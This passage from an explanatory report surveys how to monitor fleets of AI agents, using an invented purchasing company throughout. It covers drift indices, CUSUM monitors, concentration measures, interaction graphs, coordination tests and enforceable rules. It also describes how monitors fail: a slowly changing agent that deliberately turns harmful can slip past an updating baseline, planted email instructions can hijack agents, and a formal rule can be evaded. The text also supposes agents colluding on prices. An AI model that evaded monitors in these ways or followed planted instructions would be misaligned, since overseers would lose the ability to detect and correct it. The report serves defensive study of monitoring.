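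Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in office automation, finance and compliance. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Rath reduced drift by 81.5% by combining three countermeasures: summarising old interactions, sending work to the more stable agents, and reminding agents of examples from the baseline period.

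We can learn little about real agents from these figures, because the speed of drift in a simulation depends on the author's assumptions. The paper's limitations section refers to data from enterprise applications in financial services, although everything else in the paper describes a simulation. The link with human interventions is also partly circular, because the rate of intervention is one of the 12 parts of the index.

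The list of measurements is still useful, but averaging them can hide a serious problem. Suppose every measurement stands at 0.94, and then the similarity of answers drops to zero because the agent starts giving completely different answers to the same question. Similarity has a weight of 10%, so the index falls only to about 0.85, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm.

### Detection and repair in real runs

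Dubey's monitor avoids this by keeping a separate CUSUM for each of three channels: the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as the tool used and any error. It raises the alarm based on whichever total is highest.

The purchasing example needed two known error rates, 2% and 5%. A monitor for all kinds of failure can't be given the second rate, because nobody knows in advance what the failure will look like. Dubey trained the monitor only on healthy runs, to predict an agent's next step from the steps so far. A step is more surprising when the monitor predicts it less well. CUSUM adds up any surprise above a fixed allowance, and Dubey set the threshold using healthy runs kept out of the training.

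The data consisted of 2,823 runs, 770 of them from live agents using real tools. Dubey planted failures in many of the runs. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the monitor caught 48 to 100% of loops. It caught 66 to 86% of sudden changes of goal in four of the five sets that contained them, but at most 20% of cases where an agent received the wrong document. Such errors change what an agent reads but not how it behaves. Adding measurements of the content, such as whether a search result matched the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

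The monitor scored each step in about 0.2 milliseconds, but it needs to collect evidence over multiple steps. On a public collection of agent runs that Dubey hadn't built, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of failures at its chosen threshold. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, before the total could build up. This kind of monitor is better suited to agents that work for hours than to short tasks.

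The monitor also did poorly on failures that arose on their own. In 30 runs with no planted failures, it caught one of the three cases in which an agent made up a figure. Seven other runs ended without an answer, and a few lines of code that checked for a missing answer caught all seven.

Simple checks also did well in a larger test. One recalculated the agent's total from the results its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures with no false positives in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey had designed the checks after inspecting failures from the same test, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. There, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false positives. The invented company could use such checks wherever it knows what a correct purchase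 looks like, and keep the statistical monitor for everything else.

Dubey then tried to repair 55 failed runs that the checks, not CUSUM, had flagged. The system returned each agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and told it which check had failed. This rescued 45% of the runs. Retrying from the same step without that hint rescued 16%, so some of the benefit came from simply trying again. Over all 120 runs in that experiment, the share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs broke no run that had been correct. Repairs after CUSUM alarms worked less well. In 25 live runs with five kinds of planted failure, retrying fixed only sudden changes of goal, in four cases out of five, since a problem such as a broken tool is still there on the next attempt.

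If a price list shows €480 for a chair that costs €840, the telemetry looks normal, and only an outside source can reveal the mistake. Every monitor in the study that relied on how surprising each step was also missed slow changes of goal, because no single step was surprising enough.

### Slow drift and a baseline that keeps updating

Since baselines age, it is tempting to recalculate them continually from recent data. But then slow drift can become part of the baseline.

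Suppose an agent's error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. The monitor compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 0.5 points. The difference is always 0.25 points, so the error rate reaches 5% after 30 weeks without triggering an alarm.

Helm and colleagues show that this is a general property of updating baselines. The monitor can detect a lasting change only while its reference window still contains data from before the change. Once the window has moved past that data, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its reference also moves, because the total stops rising once the reference has caught up. In their simulation of five agents, an updating monitor failed to detect an agent that deliberately turned harmful when the agent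 changed slowly enough.

A frozen reference prevents this. If the invented company keeps 2% as the normal rate and runs the CUSUM described above, the alarm will almost certainly come before the error rate reaches 3%. But a frozen reference also flags legitimate change. In the same simulation, agents had to learn new facts as their environment changed, and a monitor with a frozen reference repeatedly raised false alarms. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. They haven't proved this, and their theorem about slow attackers assumes more stable data than their simulation produced.

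Running both baselines is probably the most practical choice for a company. The updating baseline adjusts to seasonal changes and detects sudden ones, while the frozen baseline shows how far the agent's behaviour has moved since somebody last approved it. When their results differ, a person has to find out why. If the company changed the model or the prompt, it can check a new sample of the agent's work and freeze a new baseline from it. It should compare the new baseline with the old one before adopting it; otherwise drift will still enter the baseline, just in larger steps. Checking the sample also matters because any misbehaviour in it would become part of the standard for normal.

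## Measuring concentration and collective patterns

A fleet can become unsafe while every agent in it matches its own baseline. Suppose each of the invented company's 200 agents may spend up to €1,500 a day and reaches that limit about once a month. One morning a supplier announces a paper shortage, and all 200 agents reach their limits before lunch. Each agent has done only what it does every month, but together they have spent €300,000, and the company may be unable to pay its staff.

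The agents acted together here because they all depended on the same announcement. In other cases, agents act together because they influence one another, and a monitor needs different measurements to detect this influence.

### The concentration index

Concentration is the degree to which many agents depend on the same model, supplier, data or strategy. The usual measure comes from economics, where competition authorities use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. If 60% of the invented company's agents run on one AI model, 25% on a second and 15% on a third, the index is:

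```
H = 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²
  = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225
  = 0.445
```

The index is 1 if all agents use the same model, and 1/n if n models have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 2.2, so the company's three model suppliers protect it only slightly better than an even split between two would.

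The company can calculate the index for anything its agents share:

| What the agents share | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.445 | 2.2 |
| Packaging supplier | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Payment tool | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Buying strategy | 95%, 5% | 0.905 | 1.1 |
| Price data | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The worst problem is that all 200 agents take their prices from one data service. A wrong price there could mislead every agent, whichever model it runs on, and a check of only the models would miss this dependence. Strategy is also easy to overlook because no contract or invoice records it, but a shared rule to buy the cheapest offer led 140 agents to one packaging supplier.

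The result depends on what the company counts. If the third model runs only 30 agents, but they make all the payments, its share is 15% of agents and 100% of payments. Suppliers that look separate may also rely on the same cloud company, which the company can't see from a list of supplier names.

### Correlated failure

Shares don't show how often agents actually fail together. For that, the company needs the correlation between their failures, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. If every pair of agents has the same correlation, a fleet of n agents carries as much independent information as this many unrelated agents:

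```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 9.6
```

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n unrelated measurements divides the variance by n, but a correlation of ρ between them multiplies that smaller variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, an average over 200 agents is as uncertain as an average over about 10 unrelated ones, and even a million agents would be equivalent to no more than 10. If all 200 agents rate a supplier as reliable, the company should treat that as roughly ten independent opinions.

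Correlation also makes days with many failures more common, along with days with none. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of failing on any given day, so about four fail on an average day, whatever the correlation. If the failures are unrelated, the company will practically never have 20 on the same day. With a correlation of 0.1, it would have 20 or more on about one day in 17, according to a standard statistical model of correlated failures (the beta-binomial). It would also have no failures on over half of all days, compared with fewer than 2% of days if the failures were unrelated. The fleet would therefore often seem more reliable than it is, and each agent's own failure rate would stay at a normal 2%.

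Two fleets with the same concentration index can carry different risks. The invented company's split of 60%, 25% and 15% across models gives an index of 0.445. If failures are correlated only between agents that use the same model, with a correlation of 0.1, the fleet is equivalent to about 20 unrelated agents. If failures of agents on different models also have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, the fleet is equivalent to only 13, although the index is unchanged.

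The company can estimate the correlation from its records. If failures were unrelated, the number of agents failing each day would have a variance of about 3.9, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise that to about 82. But the records contain only past failures. If the main model has never gone down, the estimate leaves out the risk of an outage, which would stop 120 agents at once, along with any monitor built on the same model. It makes sense to use the correlation for familiar failures and the shares for those that haven't happened yet.

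### Indicators from financial regulators

Regulators have a similar problem on a larger scale, since many banks may depend on the same few AI companies. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that regulators could collect, several of which have natural equivalents inside a company.

| FSB indicator | Equivalent at the invented company |
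|---|---|
| Critical AI services that depend on one provider or closely connected providers | Ordering, payment and supplier checks that would stop if one model failed |
| Market shares of providers of models, hardware, infrastructure and data | Share of agents' calls that go to each provider |
| Cost and time of switching to another provider | Days needed to move agents to another model and build new baselines |
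| Number of institutions that use each popular pre-trained model | Number of agents on each model |

British surveys cited in the report suggest that these figures can change quickly. In 2024, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that financial firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. Firms considered only about 16% of AI applications implemented by third parties highly material, so an outage might affect many firms without stopping their most important work.

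The combined share of the top three model providers doesn't determine the concentration index. If all the other providers were tiny, the index would be about 0.06 with the 44% split equally among the three, and about 0.19 with nearly all of it held by one.

Regulators have made less progress in measuring whether institutions' AI systems behave alike. The FSB knows of no direct indicator for this and finds little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets, though it mentions a working paper linking ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. The invented company could also learn from an outage. If its main model goes down for an hour, the company can list the agents that stopped, then look for agents on other models that slowed down too.

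Fewer than half of the authorities the FSB surveyed collect monitoring data every year, and none collect it more often. That would be far too slow for a fleet in which 140 agents can change supplier within a week. A company that already collects its agents' telemetry could recalculate the shares every hour.

The FSB's work in 2026 focuses more on what happens when a shared dependency fails. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once, or a technology they share, as Martin reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). The draft practices published in June also cover risks from outside suppliers. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, recommends a central inventory of AI systems, which a company needs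 in order to calculate shares.

The final version appeared on 15 October with stronger recommendations on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An inventory of agents will therefore go out of date even if the company buys nothing new.

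### Interaction graphs

To detect agents influencing one another, a monitor can draw an interaction graph. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an edge, an arrow from one node to another. A chain of edges is a path. One path at the invented company might look like this:

```
supplier's email
  → agent 31 (reads mail)
  → agent 88 (updates suppliers' records)
  → agent 12 (pays invoices)
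  → bank
```

SentinelAgent, the monitoring system He and colleagues published in May 2025, checks for anomalies at three levels. A node is anomalous if an agent or tool acts outside its role, for example if agent 31 opens the payroll records. An edge is anomalous if the interaction is suspicious, for example if a message to agent 88 contains instructions planted in the email. A path can be anomalous even if every node and edge on it looks normal. In the example, all three agents do their jobs, but together they let an unverified email determine where the company sends its money.

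The monitor draws a graph of all the interactions the system's design allows, then adds the ones that actually occur. One language model checks the nodes for manipulated prompts and invented tool calls, and another tool checks the edges for planted instructions. The monitor also compares each path with a library of risky ones. If a path matches, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter threshold, and if those checks still find nothing, it refers the case to a person.

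He and colleagues use a language model to suggest risky paths based on the agents' capabilities and permissions, and security experts then correct and extend this library. The researchers decided against treating every unexpected path as an attack because that would cause too many false alarms. The library can't contain a danger that neither the model nor the experts identified.

The first case study was an email assistant whose three agents classified, summarised and answered messages. In one staged attack, a malicious email led the assistant to send an unauthorised reply. In the other, the attacker tried to extract private information such as calendar details. Both attacks overlapped with a path that ordinary emails take, so the monitor also had to examine the content of messages and the settings of tool calls.

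The second case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which one agent directs others that handle files, browse the web and run code. Malicious code, disguised as part of a request for a summary, reached the agent that runs code. The monitor traced the failure from the original request to the harmful action.

He et al. report that the monitor detected all three attacks they staged. Three staged attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the case studies don't measure false alarms. Each attack also started with a malicious input from outside, so the case studies provide no evidence about whether the monitor would notice agents that began to coordinate on their own.

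### Message rates, new links and synchronised actions

Simple message counts can reveal patterns that aren't in any library. If agents 12 and 88 normally exchange 20 messages a day and suddenly exchange 400, they may be stuck in a loop or passing an error back and forth. The drift tests for single agents work here too, with a baseline for each edge instead of each agent.

The monitor can also flag new links. A group of 200 agents has 39,800 possible one-way links, of which a company might regularly use only a few hundred. Many new links will be harmless, such as those between agents that start a project together, so the monitor could prioritize links that create a new route to something important. A first message from the mail-reading agent to the payment agent deserves more attention than one between two agents that compare paper prices.

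Synchronisation is easy to test for because the company can calculate how often actions would coincide by chance. If each of 200 agents places one packaging order at a random minute of an eight-hour day, five or more orders will fall in the same minute about once a month. Ten in one minute would practically never happen by chance. But such a cluster shows only that the agents' timing is related. The agents may have agreed on a time, or they may all be responding to prices that the supplier publishes at nine o'clock every morning.

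A graph of messages alone leaves out agents that coordinate through a shared spreadsheet, so the monitor should add shared files as nodes.

### Tests of whether a group acts together

Some coordination leaves no trace in messages or shared files. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied it with a guessing game for ten agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 40 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 8, the next total will be 40 too high, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely. To hit the target, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

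Riedl tested for synergy, which is information that several agents provide jointly but not separately. A lamp controlled by two switches, one at each end of a hallway, is an everyday example. The position of one switch doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on, but the positions of both do. One of the tests calculates:

```
S = I(V now; V next) − sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

V = the group's error (its total minus the target)
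X = one agent's guess minus an equal share of the target
I = mutual information: how much knowing one quantity
    reduces uncertainty about another
```

S is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the total obtained by adding up what each agent's guess provides separately. A negative S doesn't rule out coordination, because if all ten agents behave alike, the formula subtracts the same information ten times.

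Another test measures how well two agents' current guesses together predict both agents' next guesses. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error.

Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's habits but destroyed any coordination between them.

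The main experiment had 600 groups of agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In a third of the groups, the agents received only the rules of the game. In another third, each agent also received a persona with an occupation and personality traits. In the rest, the agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

Taken together, the groups showed synergy under all three sets of instructions. Three agents' guesses helped predict the next error only in groups whose agents were told to think about the others. Yet the share of groups that hit the target did not differ significantly between the instructions. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly kept overshooting in both directions.

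These tests are still hard to use on a single fleet. On the test in the formula, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a statistically significant score, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence becomes strong only when Riedl pools hundreds of groups, but the invented company has just one fleet.

Scale is another problem. The company's 200 agents form 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million groups of three. Riedl takes the median of these, which works well if all the agents coordinate. If only five do, that affects just 10 of the 19,900 pairs, and the median will hardly change.

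The tests may be more useful to researchers for now. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts need this kind of evidence. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking, since it also arises in very simple systems. The study used only one task, and an office full of purchasing agents has no single hidden target to measure the group's error against.

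### Errors that spread between models

Agents that share their reasoning can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also spread them. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, June 2026) measured both effects with multiple-choice questions. Two small open models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, first answered on their own. Each then answered again after receiving both its own reasoning and the other's.

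| Subject | Model | Correct alone | Correct after exchange | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58 questions) | Phi-3 | 60.3% | 93.1% | 20 | 1 |
| | Gemma-2 | 87.9% | 93.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning (110 questions) | Phi-3 | 94.5% | 98.2% | 6 | 2 |
| | Gemma-2 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking (98 questions) | Phi-3 | 83.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
| | Gemma-2 | 90.8% | 89.8% | 5 | 6 |

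Phi-3, the weaker model, gained a lot from the exchange, correcting 37 errors and making 6 new ones across the three subjects. Gemma-2 gained little, correcting 14 errors but making 10 new ones. A third model, Llama 3.2, then read the original reasoning and the revised answers and chose a final answer. It scored 88.8% on networking, worse than Gemma-2 alone.

Some of the new errors may have nothing to do with the other model's reasoning. A model that answers a question twice may change its answer anyway, and Sakib and Das did not include a condition in which a model reconsidered only its own reasoning. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of communication between models, better isolates the effect of communication on the answer by keeping the receiving model's earlier reasoning and answer fixed across communication conditions.

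Despite the title of their paper, Sakib and Das don't show that runtime monitoring prevents errors from spreading. They define a monitor that measures how similar two models' reasoning is:

```
distance = 1 − similarity of the two models' reasoning
```

A large distance is supposed to reveal a disagreement before the models settle on an answer. But the results measure the effect of exchanging reasoning, and the paper reports no detection rate, false positive rate, or other separate results for the monitor. It also doesn't compare accuracy with and without the monitor.

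The measure also has a weakness that better data wouldn't remove. If agent 31 at the invented company wrongly concludes that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and agent 88 accepts its reasoning, the distance between them shrinks. The monitor could raise an alarm while the two disagree, but once they share the error, they look like two agents that agree on a fact. A better check would compare the claim with an outside source, such as a public register of insolvencies.

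### Telling cooperation from harmful coordination

The main difficulty with all these measurements is that useful cooperation and harmful coordination can produce the same statistical pattern. Suppose three freight companies' agents bid for the invented company's deliveries every week, and a different one makes the lowest bid each time. The record of winning bids would be the same whether each freight company had empty lorries in a different week or the agents had learned to take turns so that each could charge more when its turn came.

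The company's own agents may coordinate because somebody wants them to. If agents 40 and 41 divide the stationery orders to avoid buying the same items, their actions depend strongly on each other, and a good test for coordination should detect that. Even in Riedl's game, where all agents had the same goal, synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, meaning the agents also provided overlapping information.

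The company could keep a list of the cooperation it expects, including which agents are involved and why. The monitor would then raise an alarm only for cooperation that isn't on the list. That should reduce false alarms, but agents 40 and 41 could still use their approved cooperation for something harmful, such as steering all their orders to one supplier.

When the pattern of actions is inconclusive, outcomes can help. For the freight bids, the company could ask a fourth company for a quote. If its price is similar, the rotation is probably harmless. If it is 20% lower, somebody should investigate, although the fourth company may simply be cheaper.

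A small experiment can sometimes reveal why agents act together. If packaging orders cluster just after nine, when the price list arrives, the company could send the list to half the agents an hour later. If those agents then order just after ten, the price list explains the cluster. If they still order just after nine, they are responding to something else, possibly the other agents.

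## Setting the limits of acceptable risk

A person has to set a limit before a monitor can act on a measurement. For example, the invented company can calculate that 70% of its packaging orders go to one supplier, but someone must decide what share is too high.

### From a worry to a rule

A manager at the invented company might worry that agents will "pay the wrong people". No program can check that as it stands. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, make such worries precise with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation and self-driving cars. It starts with the people a system affects and what they value, then works towards a rule that software can apply:

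```
who is affected   the finance department
what they value   money reaches the suppliers who earned it
possible loss     a payment goes to a fraudster
behaviour         an agent pays an account it found in an email
requirement       agents pay only accounts that belong to suppliers
specification     refuse any payment to an account that is not
                  in the supplier register
```

The specification is testable, because two people who apply it to last month's payments will get the same list of refusals. The requirement is still too vague, because it gives a program no way to determine who owns an account.

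Many people leave the requirements for agents unstated or too general. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are safe or secure. It found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining unsafe.

### Prohibitions, budgets, sequences and statistical limits

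The invented company might write its limits like this:

| Kind of limit | Rule at the invented company |
|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | No purchasing agent may open the payroll records |
| Budget for money | No agent may spend more than €1,500 in 24 hours, and the fleet no more than €100,000 |
| Budget for volume | No agent may order more than 12 toner cartridges in a week |
| Budget for rate | No agent may place more than 60 orders in an hour |
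| Sequence | An agent may pay an invoice only after matching it to a delivery |
| Statistical limit | Pause an agent if its error rate appears to have risen above 2% |

The monitor needs only the proposed action to apply a prohibition, but it also needs a record of earlier actions to apply a budget. With the volume budget, the monitor would have refused the fourth toner order, and the agent would never have reached 40.

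If the company applies its €1,500 daily limit by calendar day, an agent can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this, but requires the monitor to store the time of every payment.

Shared budgets are harder to get right. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example rule that refuses a transfer if it would raise a team's spending in the past 24 hours above its limit. Suppose the invented company's fleet has spent €98,000 of its €100,000 budget, and two agents each propose a €1,500 order at the same moment. Each order fits within the budget, but the two together exceed it. The monitor therefore has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the other.

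### Which limits suit automatic enforcement

A monitor can enforce a limit automatically if it can tell, before an action happens, that the action would break the limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a version of this for monitors that approve or refuse each action in advance. Prohibitions, budgets, and rules that one action must come before another all meet this condition.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A late confirmation might still arrive, so the agent never clearly breaks the rule. Refusing the payment would also stop agents that were going to obtain the confirmation. The company could instead refuse a second payment to a supplier until the first has been confirmed, because the monitor can check whether a confirmation has arrived.

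Fixed rules may be able to enforce most written requirements. Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks with checkable requirements and found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of them. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mainly of the details an agent supplies when it calls a tool. The enforceable share is probably lower in an ordinary company, because someone had already made the benchmark requirements precise.

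Statistical limits are less suited to automatic enforcement because no single order breaks them and the error rate can exceed 2% by chance. The monitor could still pause one agent while a person checks its work, but it shouldn't shut down the fleet on that evidence alone. Doshi and colleagues similarly require a person to confirm only ambiguous or high-stakes actions, and let low-risk ones proceed.

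### Policies on execution paths

Sometimes two permitted steps are harmful together. Suppose an agent is allowed to read suppliers' sealed bids so it can compare them, and to email suppliers so it can arrange deliveries. If it reads one supplier's bid and then emails a competitor, it could reveal the first supplier's price. A permission check would allow both steps, and the agent needs both permissions to do its job.

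*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines policies on execution paths, the steps an agent has taken so far. A policy takes the agent's identity, its path, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission check is a special case that ignores the path and the shared record.

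For the sealed bids, the output would be 1 if the agent has read a bid and is about to email a competing supplier. The monitor can store a note that agent 40 has read the bid, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. If agent 40 then delegates the email to agent 41, the monitor needs the shared record, because agent 41's own path contains no bid.

The paper combines the outputs of all policies into one score for the step:

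```
score = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

If ten policies each give a 0.05 probability of a violation, the combined score is 0.40, which is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If all ten policies react to the same unusual supplier, the true probability could be as low as 0.05, and the monitor might block harmless work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that companies only log the results of new policies at first, so that they can find such problems before enforcing the policies.

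A low limit on the risk of each action doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If every action at the invented company had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation, a million actions a day would produce about ten violations daily. To average one a month, the company would need to reduce the risk per action to about 1 in 30 million.

Kaptein and colleagues connect the two with a risk budget, the expected number of tasks with violations that an organisation will tolerate. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from the fleet without exceeding that budget. Useful work has to be part of the aim because a monitor that blocked everything would meet any budget.

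The paper measures a task's risk by the score at its last step, which can miss earlier violations. One of its example policies gives a positive score when an agent sends sensitive data outside the organisation, and zero for any other action. If an agent sends the data and then files a note, that policy adds nothing to the final score. Using the highest score from any step would avoid this.

The paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. The system's scores currently indicate severity rather than tested probabilities. To turn them into probabilities, somebody would have to label many runs as violations or acceptable behaviour. Until then, a company can use the scores to rank actions but can't add them up to check whether it is within its risk budget.

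### Runtime verification

Runtime verification is an established way to check rules about order and time. Engineers write a rule in formal logic, and a program compares the running system's records with it. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, presents it as a complement to proving that a system is safe before use, which depends on having a complete model of the system. A rule for payments might look like this:

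```
always, for every payee p:
    if transfer(p), then known_payee(p) at some earlier time
```

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that can also include time limits. In a demonstration with logs the researchers wrote themselves, a data export passed if the user had consented 12 hours earlier and failed if the user had consented 48 hours earlier.

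Five general rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack agents. The rules also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, largely because of limitations in the records. For example, one rule required approval before every transfer, but the recorded runs contained no approvals, so it flagged every transfer.

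A rule that used more of the history did better, flagging a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers found a way to evade this rule, and a stricter version prevented this without changing either rate.

Formal rules can't check what a text means. A rule can detect that an agent emailed a supplier after reading a contract, but not whether the email misrepresents the contract. R-Judge is a collection of agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve problems such as bad advice or misinformation. The five general rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, along with 16.3% of its safe ones.

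The choice of logic also restricts which limits can be expressed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that simple temporal logic can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but not a maximum false positive rate over a rolling window. The rate limit requires a logic with arithmetic.

Translating a written policy into logic can also introduce mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the two versions should agree in every situation the system can reach, but that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether "approve large orders first" covers five small orders to the same supplier, and the company has to decide before anybody can write the formal rule.

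Some rules need a language model to interpret text. *Sapien* (2026) limits the model to a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The answer can only add a restriction to the fixed rules. If someone tricks the model into answering yes, the agent still can't send the email to an address those rules forbid.

### ProbGuard: estimating the chance of an unsafe state

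The rules described so far take effect when an agent is about to break them, which may be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict violations earlier, based on what usually happens next.

First, experts choose yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. Three conditions give at most eight states, and ten give up to 1,024.

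Next, the system counts transitions in recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in the next step 31 of those times, so the estimated probability is 16.8%. The method normally adds one to the count of every transition that experts consider possible, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

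ProbGuard uses this chain to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. If that chance exceeds a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The invented company could apply this to duplicate orders. An agent is in a normal state when it has no unconfirmed orders, a risky state when it is waiting for a confirmation, and an unsafe state once it has placed the same order twice.

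| Current state | Next: normal | Next: risky | Next: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Within one step, the chance of a duplicate is 0 from normal and 0.10 from risky. Within two steps, it is 0.005 from normal and 0.12 from risky. The chance within three steps follows from these:

```
from normal: 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.12       = 0.01075, about 1.1%
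from risky:  0.70 × 0.005 + 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.1275, about 12.8%
```

The number of steps makes a big difference. Within 100 steps, the chance is about 44% from the normal state and 51% from the risky one, so the two states look almost equally dangerous.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Intervention | Intervenes if risk exceeds | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
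|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes but also blocked more than four-fifths of the successful tasks. Warning the agent was better on both measures than stopping it at a risk of 50%. However, a warning works only if the agent responds to it.

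The researchers also tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, with driving software that wasn't based on a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the most lenient setting, which intervened when the risk exceeded 70%, it raised no false alarms in separate safe runs. But in three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation, which leaves little time to brake. At the strictest setting, warnings came up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but the false positive rate was 100%.

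The probabilities are uncertain because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that to be 95% confident an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. Even that precision might not be enough to distinguish the invented company's normal and risky states, which differ by less than 12 points.

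More runs won't help if the states leave out something important. An agent that has waited three steps may be more likely to reorder than one that has waited one, but the company's chain puts both in the same state. The company could split the risky state by waiting time, but it would then need more data for each new state.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

The company can calculate a threshold by comparing the cost of a missed harm with the cost of a needless stop. Suppose a duplicate toner order costs €300 and a needless stop costs €10 of a clerk's time. If p is the chance of a duplicate, stopping is cheaper on average when:

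```
p × 300 > (1 − p) × 10

threshold = 10 / (10 + 300) = 3.2%
```

If the company looks three steps ahead, the risk of a duplicate is 1.1% from the normal state and 12.8% from the risky state, so the monitor should let an agent continue in the normal state and stop it in the risky one. If the company looked seven steps ahead, the risk from the normal state would be 3.4%, and the monitor would stop every agent immediately. That would be a mistake, because a duplicate can happen only from the risky state, and a monitor that checks every step can safely wait until the agent gets there.

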